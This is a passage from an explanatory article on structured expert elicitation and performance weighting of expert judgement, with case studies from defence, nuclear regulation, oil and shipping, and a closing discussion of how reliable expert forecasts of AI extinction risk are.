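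Complicated methods are also harder to check. A reviewer can easily see when one pessimist accounts for most of an arithmetic average. In a fuzzy calculation, the answer may depend on how the analyst converted "unlikely" into numbers, and the experts may never have seen that conversion. Anyone who proposes such a method could compare it with a simple average on calibration questions. The Delft panels provide thousands of expert estimates for this comparison, at least for methods that accept numbers instead of words.

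## Tests of whether structured elicitation improves judgement

Organisers can also use calibration questions to test whether structured elicitation works. When they know the answers, they can compare one expert's ranges with the group's, and experts' ranges before a discussion with their ranges afterwards.

### Aircraft losses in Australia

In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence made these comparisons when forecasting losses of a type of aircraft that its forces had never flown. It had loss records from elsewhere, but needed experts to adjust them for Australian weather, crews and communications. The experts answered questions like "If a foreign air force loses a given number of aircraft because its crews are inexperienced, how many would Australia lose from a fleet of the same size over the same period?"

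Hemming and colleagues combined IDEA with the classical model. Of the 113 people invited, 20 finished the study. They answered 17 real questions and 15 calibration questions by email, in the four-step format, then discussed them at a two-day workshop and answered again in private. The researchers later dropped one calibration question because it duplicated another.

The questionnaire included links to the sources of the calibration answers, and the organisers told the experts not to open them. Some experts misread this instruction and looked up the answers, while others already knew a source or came across the answers elsewhere. Hemming and colleagues therefore excluded 11 of the 20 experts, which left nine experts and 14 questions. The table shows the results of the first round.

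| | Typical expert | Equally weighted group |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the 90% range | 5 of 14 (36%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Width of the range, as a share of the span of all the experts' answers | 31% | 63% |
| Error of the best estimate (0 is perfect, 0.31 is the worst possible) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated expert would have about a one in 800,000 chance of giving ranges that contained five or fewer of the 14 true values. The four-step question had given much better results in the studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, so the format evidently does not guarantee good ranges. Neither years of experience nor self-ratings predicted which experts would do well, though with nine people only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

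The group did much better than its members mainly because its ranges were about twice as wide. Wider ranges contain more true values however they are produced, so a useful comparison would be how the experts would have scored with every range doubled in width. Unlike uniform doubling, averaging the distributions widens the range most where the experts disagree. The group's best estimates were only slightly better than a typical expert's, although they beat those of eight of the nine experts.

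The group's ranges missed only one true value. They could not have contained it, because it lay at the upper limit of what was possible and the researchers had adjusted all the estimates to stay inside that limit. The ranges contained the other 13 true values. They may have been slightly too wide, but perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would also contain all 13 about a quarter of the time.

Performance weighting narrowed the group's ranges by 8 to 18 percentage points of the span, and they still contained 13 of the 14 true values. The accuracy score rose from 0.53 to 0.66, but only because one true value that had been below the group's median was now above it. The researchers also tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the result does not show that the weights would help on other questions. The equally weighted result does not have this weakness, because equal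 weighting does not use the answers.

### What the second round added

After the discussion, eight of the nine experts gave better-calibrated ranges, typically containing two or three more of the true values. Seven also gave more accurate best estimates. But six of the nine still failed the standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

The equally weighted group's combined score (accuracy times information) rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The four versions of performance weighting that the researchers tried all scored lower than in the first round, and two now scored lower than equal weighting.

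Discussion probably helped the individual experts, but the study can't show how much. There was no comparison group that answered twice without talking. The organisers had also changed some questions between the rounds, from ratios to numbers of aircraft, because the ratios had confused people, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer questions. Some people in the room had also seen an answer, although the organisers asked them to keep quiet while the others discussed that question.

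The discussions were also useful because the experts named more than 200 factors that could raise or lower the losses, and the department could investigate these factors even if the numbers were wrong.

The best-supported lesson is that one expert's range should not be trusted alone. Acting on it takes little effort, since the first round needed only a spreadsheet, an email and an average. The study provides weaker evidence about the value of the whole procedure, because nobody made estimates in an ordinary unstructured meeting for comparison. The data are also classified, so outsiders cannot reanalyse them.

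### Cross-validation with the Delft database

Testing whether performance weights help requires data from many panels. Roger Cooke has collected such data for decades in what became the Delft database. According to Cooke and Goossens, its first 45 panels supplied more than 67,000 probability distributions, most of them about volcanoes, dams and nuclear installations. The early studies differed greatly in design, with between 4 and 77 experts each, so the main recent tests use later studies.

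Researchers can seldom check the answers to a panel's real questions. They can, however, hide some of the calibration questions from the calculation that sets the weights, which is called cross-validation. With ten calibration questions, it works like this:

- Set two questions aside and calculate the experts' weights from the other eight.
- Use those weights to combine the experts' answers to the two hidden questions, and score the result.
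- Score the equally weighted combination on the same two questions.
- Repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing two questions from ten, and average the scores.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied cross-validation to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts.

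| | 33 studies | 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights had the higher combined score | 26 | 42 |
| Typical ratio of the two combined scores | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Probability of so many wins if the methods were equally good | Less than 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 5.5 million |

This is strong evidence that the advantage is not just luck, but it is much smaller than it first appears. When Colson and Cooke scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, the typical ratio for the 33 studies was 3.36.

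The higher combined score of performance weights also comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, equal weights scored slightly better on accuracy, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) In the 33 studies, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

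Someone planning a budget might accept slightly less accuracy in exchange for ranges half as wide. For an engineer deciding whether a shut-off is good enough, a true value outside the range is a bigger problem than a wide range. The classical model's accuracy score does not reflect this because, as Hemming and colleagues point out, it penalises ranges that contain the true value too often. On their 14 questions, a group whose ranges contained 12 true values could score 0.97, while one whose ranges contained 13 could score at most 0.66.

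Scoring on two hidden questions is also crude. If both true values fall inside an expert's ranges, the accuracy score is 0.94 when one is above the expert's median and the other below, but only 0.36 when both are above or both below. Averaging over many splits and many studies removes much of this noise, although the splits within a study reuse the same few questions.

The experts' weights can be very unstable. In one study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, there were 560 ways to choose the questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. This matters to a company because it will run one panel and use one set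 of weights.

### When performance weights help most

The quality of a panel's best expert is the best guide to whether performance weights will outperform equal weights. This makes sense, since weighting can favour a good expert only if the panel has one. Performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on the hidden questions when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below 0.5. The numbers of experts and calibration questions made less difference.

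Few of the studies concern engineered systems. The list in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), an earlier version of the 49-study paper, includes volcanoes, child health insurance and food prices after Brexit. Five of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke tested are closer to hazard analysis:

| Subject | Experts | Calibration questions | Performance-weighted score ÷ equally weighted score |
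|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew error | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Airport safety | 6 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Fire prevention and control | 4 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Air traffic controller error | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Underground cast-iron gas pipes | 11 | 10 | 0.8 |

The results are mixed, and five studies are too few to say whether weighting works better or worse for safety than for other subjects. Equal weights did better in the gas pipe study, which is probably the closest of the five to an ordinary reliability problem.

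### Gains that need no weights

Some users want only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get one: average the experts' medians, average their whole distributions and take the median of the result, or weight the distributions by the experts' performance before averaging them and taking the median.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

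Over 570 questions, averaging medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of averaging them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means that the error fell by about 39%. Equal weights alone reduced it by about 32%, so performance weights removed only about another 12% of the remaining error. This comparison also favoured performance weights, because they were scored on the same questions used to set them.

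A company that can't find good calibration questions can still get most of this improvement by asking experts for ranges as well as best estimates, then averaging their distributions.

### The dispute over performance weighting

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights worked on new questions. In 2008 he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, 9 or more wins would happen about 21% of the time, so Clemen found no significant difference.

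Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed the numbers, but objected to the method because removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well. The weights then favour a bad prediction of the removed question, which is the one they are used to predict.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined chance of tails is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, even though the group now has to predict the missing tail. Removing a head instead lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

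The example is a little unfair to Clemen, because it assumes a perfectly balanced record. With seven heads and three tails, removing a head would still leave the weights favouring heads, which is the right prediction. Over many random records, these effects even out if each prediction gets its own score. But the classical model scores all the predictions together, so the effects need not even out and Cooke's objection may still hold.

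Cooke ran a better test on 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, splitting each study's questions in half and testing the weights set on each half against the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.5%. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of at least 21. Both figures assume that the two halves of each study are independent, although they share the same experts.

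Other researchers got less consistent results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but not in an expanded set of 40. Some of the disagreement may come from the programs used, which gave different scores for the same data. The program used for the 33-study and 49-study results also had errors, which researchers found and corrected after its first use. Cooke co-wrote both papers and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the data are public, so others can repeat the work.

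Bolger and Rowe (2015) raised a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of how much someone knows about a subject. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in the subtitle of their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data*, that only experimental evidence will determine whether weighting is useful.

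The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The database shows that weights based on answers to some questions improve the combined score on similar ones, but not that the weights measure knowledge of the subject rather than skill at setting ranges. An experiment could separate these by teaching some participants about valves and others about probability, then checking which group receives higher weights and which does better on new questions about valves.

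Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. For each study, they made 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel should look like one of these. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was above the 95th percentile of the artificial panels, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore better than others, at least on the calibration questions.

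Equal weights can be at least as good as performance weights even when experts really differ in skill, so Cooke and colleagues are wrong to go further and argue that anyone who favours equal weights must believe the differences are luck. Suppose two experts make independent errors, and the second's errors have twice the variance of the first's. The variance of their equal average is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 times that of the better expert alone, so giving the better expert all the weight would make the estimate worse. In the actual studies, performance weights had a larger advantage where one expert received all the weight (a ratio of 2.0, against 1.4 elsewhere), which is a better argument for weighting than the shuffling test.

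### From calibration questions to rare accidents

All these tests use questions with answers that can be checked. A hazard analyst may want to know how often a tank will explode, and if the answer is once in a million years, the estimate can't be checked against experience. The tests therefore don't establish whether an expert who estimates valve failures well also estimates explosions well.

Cooke and Goossens offer a practical argument for assuming that performance on calibration questions carries over to the questions that can't be checked. A subject with real experts must also have related measurements, and those can supply calibration questions. Once the experts have answered, the company has to decide how much influence each should have on the remaining questions, and most people would give less to someone who was confidently wrong than to someone who did well. This is a good reason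 to distrust an expert who missed nearly everything, but a much weaker reason to prefer an expert with an accuracy score of 0.8 to one with a score of 0.3.

Rare accidents differ from most calibration questions in ways that could matter. A technician may have learned from hundreds of valve tests how wide a range to give, but nobody gets comparable feedback on explosions. Skill at judging known quantities also would not help much with a cause that no one on the panel has thought of.

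If the skill does not carry over, performance weighting could do harm. It typically produces much narrower ranges, which are justified by the chosen experts' performance on other questions. On a question where everyone is guessing, the company would get a narrower range that is no more likely to contain the truth.

In the Australian study, the group's ranges became slightly wider after discussion on the calibration questions but narrower on the real ones. Hemming and colleagues think the wording caused the difference, because the real questions started from a given number of losses and the calibration questions did not. If wording alone can have that effect, experts may well behave differently when they move from counting failures to estimating a tiny probability.

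The most direct test is to check a panel's answers to its real questions once the true answers are known. Colson and Cooke say that this is rarely possible, but it would be easy for the company with 400 new valves, which will know in a year how many failed. Checking a few dozen panels like that would show whether the weights improved the forecasts that people needed.

Researchers could also use the existing database to test weighting by holding back all the calibration questions on one topic rather than a random selection. For example, they could set weights using questions about equipment and test them on questions about human error. If the advantage of weighting shrank as the topics became less alike, it would be rash to rely on it for judgements about an explosion.

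The effect of rarity could be tested in a similar way, using records from a whole industry that the experts have not seen. The weights would be based on questions about events that happen every month at a typical plant, and the test questions would cover events that happen there once in ten, a hundred or a thousand years. Ten years of records from a thousand plants would cover 10,000 plant-years and include about ten of the once-in-a-thousand-years events, on average. They would have only a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in a million years at each plant, so applying the test results to events that rare would still mean extrapolating by a factor of a thousand.

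## Structured elicitation in safety practice

Much of structured elicitation was developed in nuclear power, where regulators set rules for accidents that have rarely or never happened. Opponents of such a rule can challenge the number behind it, so regulators have good reason to record where their numbers came from.

### From informal estimates to a written procedure

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 needed failure rates for many parts with little operating history. Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement* describes it as the first study to use expert judgement extensively. For pipe breaks, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analysts relied mainly on experience from outside the nuclear industry. Someone therefore had to judge how closely a reactor's pipes resemble other pipes. A 1978 study of the chemical plants at Canvey Island also took most of its data from expert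 judgement. Simola and colleagues call this traditional use of judgement informal because the experts did not document their reasoning.

Goossens and Cooke credit NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, with the first attempt to structure the whole elicitation process. Its analysts trained the experts in probability, gave them time to study the issues, questioned them individually and averaged their distributions with equal weights. The Delft researchers drew on this experience for their own fifteen-step guide, which includes a dry run before the elicitation itself.

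### Earthquakes

Designers of a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground will shake harder than a given level, which may be one expected only once in 10,000 years. Seismologists disagree about which faults are active and how quickly shaking fades with distance, and the written record covers a few centuries at best.

The SSHAC process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose guidance the NRC published in 1997. The NRC later collected lessons from about fifteen years of use, and Ake, Munson and colleagues wrote an updated version of the guidance.

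The process separates roles that scientists often mix. A resource expert supplies data without arguing for a conclusion. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator hears the proponents, tests their models against the data and builds a probability distribution, which should cover every technically defensible interpretation, not just the one the evaluator prefers. One scientist may play several roles, but must make clear which one they are playing at the time. Peer reviewers check the procedure as well as the science.

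The organisers also choose one of four levels of effort:

| Level | Who builds the distribution | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Mainly through published work |
| 2 | A small team | The team also questions individual experts |
| 3 | A larger team | Formal workshops, with peer reviewers present throughout |
| 4 | Several evaluators, each with their own distribution, and a facilitator who combines them | Formal workshops, with peer reviewers present throughout |

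Nobody can check whether level 4 gives better answers than level 2, because doing so would take 10,000 years. But the extra effort does give a fuller account of what scientists disagree about, and makes it harder for a critic to say that the team ignored a serious model.

### How often a reactor's pipes break

American reactors must have emergency cooling that can cope with the sudden, complete break of their largest coolant pipe. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and in the early 2000s the NRC considered applying its strictest requirements only to smaller, more likely breaks. To choose a dividing line, it needed to know how quickly the frequency of breaks falls as their size increases. No large break had happened, and models of how cracks grow were not good enough to estimate this on their own.

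The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) describes how the agency asked experts to estimate these frequencies. Staff first tried the method on themselves. Their answers suffered because nobody was there to explain the questionnaire, and many found it too hard to forecast over a single period of 35 years. For the expert panel, the staff used interviews and shorter periods.

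The 12 experts came from a pool of 55 candidates, 25 of whom were approached, and each had at least 25 years of relevant experience. Two came from European regulators, three represented manufacturers and plant owners, four were mainly consultants to the NRC, and three had done research for the industry. Most therefore had an employer or client with an interest in the answer, which is probably hard to avoid in such a small field.

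The panellists did not have to invent frequencies from nothing. A few of them first calculated how often some precisely described pipes would break, using either records of cracks and leaks or models of crack growth. The others could then use these "base cases" as a starting point. Each panellist picked a base case and judged how many times more or less often another pipe would break:

frequency of a break = frequency in the base case × ratio

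Suppose a base-case pipe breaks once in a million years, and a panellist thinks another pipe is three times as likely to break, with a 90% range of 0.5 to 20 times. The panellist's estimate for the second pipe is then 3 breaks in a million years, with a 90% range of 0.5 to 20. Any doubt about the base case widens that range.

An engineer can defend a relative estimate, such as "three times as likely, because it has more welds", much more easily than a bare frequency. However, panellists who start from the same base case share any error in it. The organisers deliberately used the base case as an anchor, whereas other protocols try to avoid anchoring.

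The panellists prepared their answers at home, then each spent a day with a team of engineers, a specialist in elicitation and two note-takers. They had to give reasons as well as numbers. They could revise their answers after the interview and again after a group meeting.

They mostly agreed about the causes. Nearly all of them expected breaks to start at welds, for example, and many regarded cracks and leaks as a good guide to which pipes were at risk. But their frequencies differed by several orders of magnitude, and the gap grew with the size of the break. The staff widened the ranges of the most confident panellists to allow for overconfidence, which made only a modest difference. Switching from a geometric to an arithmetic average made a much larger one, as the figures for boiling-water reactors show:

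| Opening at least this wide | Geometric average | Arithmetic average | Ratio of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | Once in 1,500 years | Once in 700 years | 2 |
| 1⅞ inches | Once in 7,700 years | Once in 2,400 years | 3 |
| 3¼ inches | Once in 34,000 years | Once in 2,900 years | 12 |
| 7 inches | Once in 140,000 years | Once in 3,800 years | 36 |
| 18 inches | Once in 670,000 years | Once in 180,000 years | 4 |

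One panellist's estimate accounts for most of the gap at 7 inches. It was roughly a hundred times higher than the others because the panellist expected corrosion cracks in the large recirculation pipes to lead directly to a large break, which would make a 7-inch opening about as frequent as a 2-inch one.

This one opinion dominates the arithmetic average. The NRC's staff used the geometric average for their main results because it was close to the panel's median and so resembled a consensus. The geometric average fairly summarises what the panel thought, but it is not evidence that the dissenter was wrong. Settling whether such cracks can become large breaks before anyone notices a leak requires evidence about the steel and the inspections.

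### What the regulator did with the answers

The staff declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose. For a rule it proposed in 2005, using an earlier draft of the results, the NRC looked for the size of break expected once in 100,000 reactor-years. The answer depended on the type of reactor, the kind of average and how cautious it wanted to be:

| Basis | Pressurised-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
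|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency | 4 to 7 inches | 6 to 14 inches |
| 95th percentile (more cautious) | 6 to 10 inches | 13 to 20 inches |

The ranges in the first row come from using both kinds of average. The choice of average matters a great deal for boiling-water reactors, because a 14-inch opening has more than five times the area of a 6-inch one.

The NRC used the more cautious row without deciding which was better, reasoning that expert opinion deserves less weight than failure data. It then increased the sizes again to allow for causes outside the panel's task, such as severe earthquakes and stuck valves. This seems a sensible way to use such an uncertain estimate, although how much margin to add was also a judgement.

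Twenty years later, in 2025, the NRC's advisers considered draft guidance on applying the dividing line to individual plants, as part of a rule on more highly enriched fuel. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) lists that rule as merged into a wider revision of reactor licensing, with a final version due in November 2026.

Only the smallest breaks have happened often enough to check the panel's estimates. For boiling-water reactors, the panel expected 6.5 in 10,000 years of operation, and the recorded rate to the end of 2006 was 5.5. This is weak evidence of skill, because the panellists already knew much of the record and many had used it as the starting point for their estimates.

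For pressurised-water reactors, the panel expected 19 small breaks in 10,000 years, compared with 4 in the record, excluding breaks in the thin tubes of steam generators. It expected more because it thought that a type of corrosion would damage more small components. This estimate is a better test of judgement, since later records could show whether the panellists were right to expect an increase.

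### Oil platforms and ships

Oil companies have less time and money for a single number. Paltrinieri and Øien (2014), in *Expert Judgment in Human Reliability Analysis*, planned a much smaller exercise to adapt a nuclear method, SPAR-H, to the oil industry. SPAR-H starts from a standard chance of human error, 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of written procedures. For an operator under high stress (a factor of 2) with poor procedures (5), the chance of a wrong diagnosis is

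0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

If the analyst rates the procedures one step worse, their factor is 20 and the result is 0.4.

Paltrinieri and Øien planned a one-day workshop with three or four experts to decide whether the standard values suited oil work. Because the budget was small, they would weight the experts equally and ask no calibration questions. They knew about anchoring and considered asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. But their form showed the experts the current value with a tick beside it and asked them to circle the tick or mark another value, which probably encourages people to keep the current value.

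They had not yet run the workshop, so the plan is not evidence that the workshop would improve the estimates. But planning it had already led them to ask a new question about the method. While preparing the questions, they noticed that SPAR-H has three unfavourable ratings for procedures but only one for training, and they wanted the experts to say whether there was a good reason for the difference.

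Rosqvist and three co-authors assessed how much a vessel traffic management system would reduce the risk of shipping accidents in the Gulf of Finland. They expressed the reduction in money and treated the decision about the system as an investment problem. A decision-maker can compare an expected saving with the price of a system, which is impossible with a rating such as "medium".

The co-authors were also the study's engineering experts, so they helped to report their own judgements. Rosqvist concluded from this and two other maritime studies that risk assessments need a separate quality check. In the resulting scheme, reviewers examine the finished assessment, and the people the decision affects can say whether it has neglected something.

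### Costs, and why companies use simpler methods

Goossens and Cooke report that past studies used between 4 and 20 experts, each for a few hours to a week. The total effort ranged from one person-month to one person-year. For the pipe-break study, the NRC's commissioners gave their instructions in March 2003, and the staff reported frequencies in April 2004 but did not publish the final report until April 2008.

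A regulator can justify this for a figure that applies to every reactor in the country, but a fuel company with seven doubtful inputs for one tank cannot spend a person-month on each. Paltrinieri and Øien similarly argue that the routine procedure has to take little effort, because human error is only a small part of an oil company's risk analysis, and expert judgement only a small part of estimating human error. They would allow more effort for the standard error probabilities and factors, because analysts settle those once and reuse them in every study.

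Even nuclear regulators match the effort they put into an elicitation to the decision it supports. Paltrinieri and Øien describe a simplified NRC guideline for assessing incidents at operating plants, which calls for two or three experts and allows a simple arithmetic average of their estimates. The NRC has since written general guidance on elicitation, after testing a draft in three pilot applications.

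Structured elicitation faces other obstacles besides cost. Bedford and colleagues recommend that the decision-maker, the experts and the analyst be different people, so that outsiders can see who judged what, but they accept that separating the roles this way may not suit every company. Formal methods are also hard to apply early in a design, before anyone has decided how to build and maintain the equipment. Simola and colleagues add that a formal procedure can seem less flexible and creative than an ordinary discussion among engineers.

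Companies may also doubt that the full procedure is worth it, because averaging a few people's private estimates seems to give much of the benefit. A single unexplained figure costs even less but is harder to defend.

### Risks from advanced AI

Some forecasters have used structured methods to estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, for which there is no record at all. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were:

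| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

In more recent work, experts answer narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the 2025 application of IDEA, divides a scenario such as a cyberattack into measurable quantities and estimates the risk when no AI is involved. Experts then judge how much an AI system with given test results would change each quantity. Panellists in the pipe-break study also started from a base case. Records of later attacks could at least show whether some of the answers were reasonable.

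Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a trustworthy model, or the forecaster's record on other questions. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers understand the physics of asteroid impacts well enough to extrapolate from thousands of small ones to large ones. Extinction from AI has no close precedent, and the tournament's forecasters did not base their answers on quantitative models. A good record at forecasting elections is weak evidence that someone can forecast such a different event.

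They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. Their objection is limited to public policy. For example, a government that restricts the release of AI models owes the people it burdens an explanation, which an unexplained percentage does not provide.

Wide disagreement does not always make estimates useless. The pipe-break panel also disagreed by orders of magnitude, and the NRC could still use its answers with a margin. But the panel could reason from cracks, leaks and small breaks, whereas AI forecasters have no comparable series of smaller events leading up to extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument on this point.

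They are less convincing when they say that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. An organiser could do far better by giving both the same questions and asking only about events with a chance below 1%. If those chances are spread evenly, the better forecaster gains 0.0025 points per question on the logarithmic score, with a variance of about the same size. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of being ahead is then roughly

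1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

That test would be large but possible. It would still not show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI. Hazard analysts face the same difficulty with tank explosions.

Governments that refuse to put a number on the risk are also judging it, because a decision to do nothing depends on a belief that the risk is small or that little can be done. A written estimate at least lets other people see and challenge that belief, which is a good reason to publish the estimates with their reasons and their full spread. But it does not justify comparing 3% or 0.38% with a fixed limit, as the NRC did with pipe breaks, because nobody knows how large a margin would be enough.
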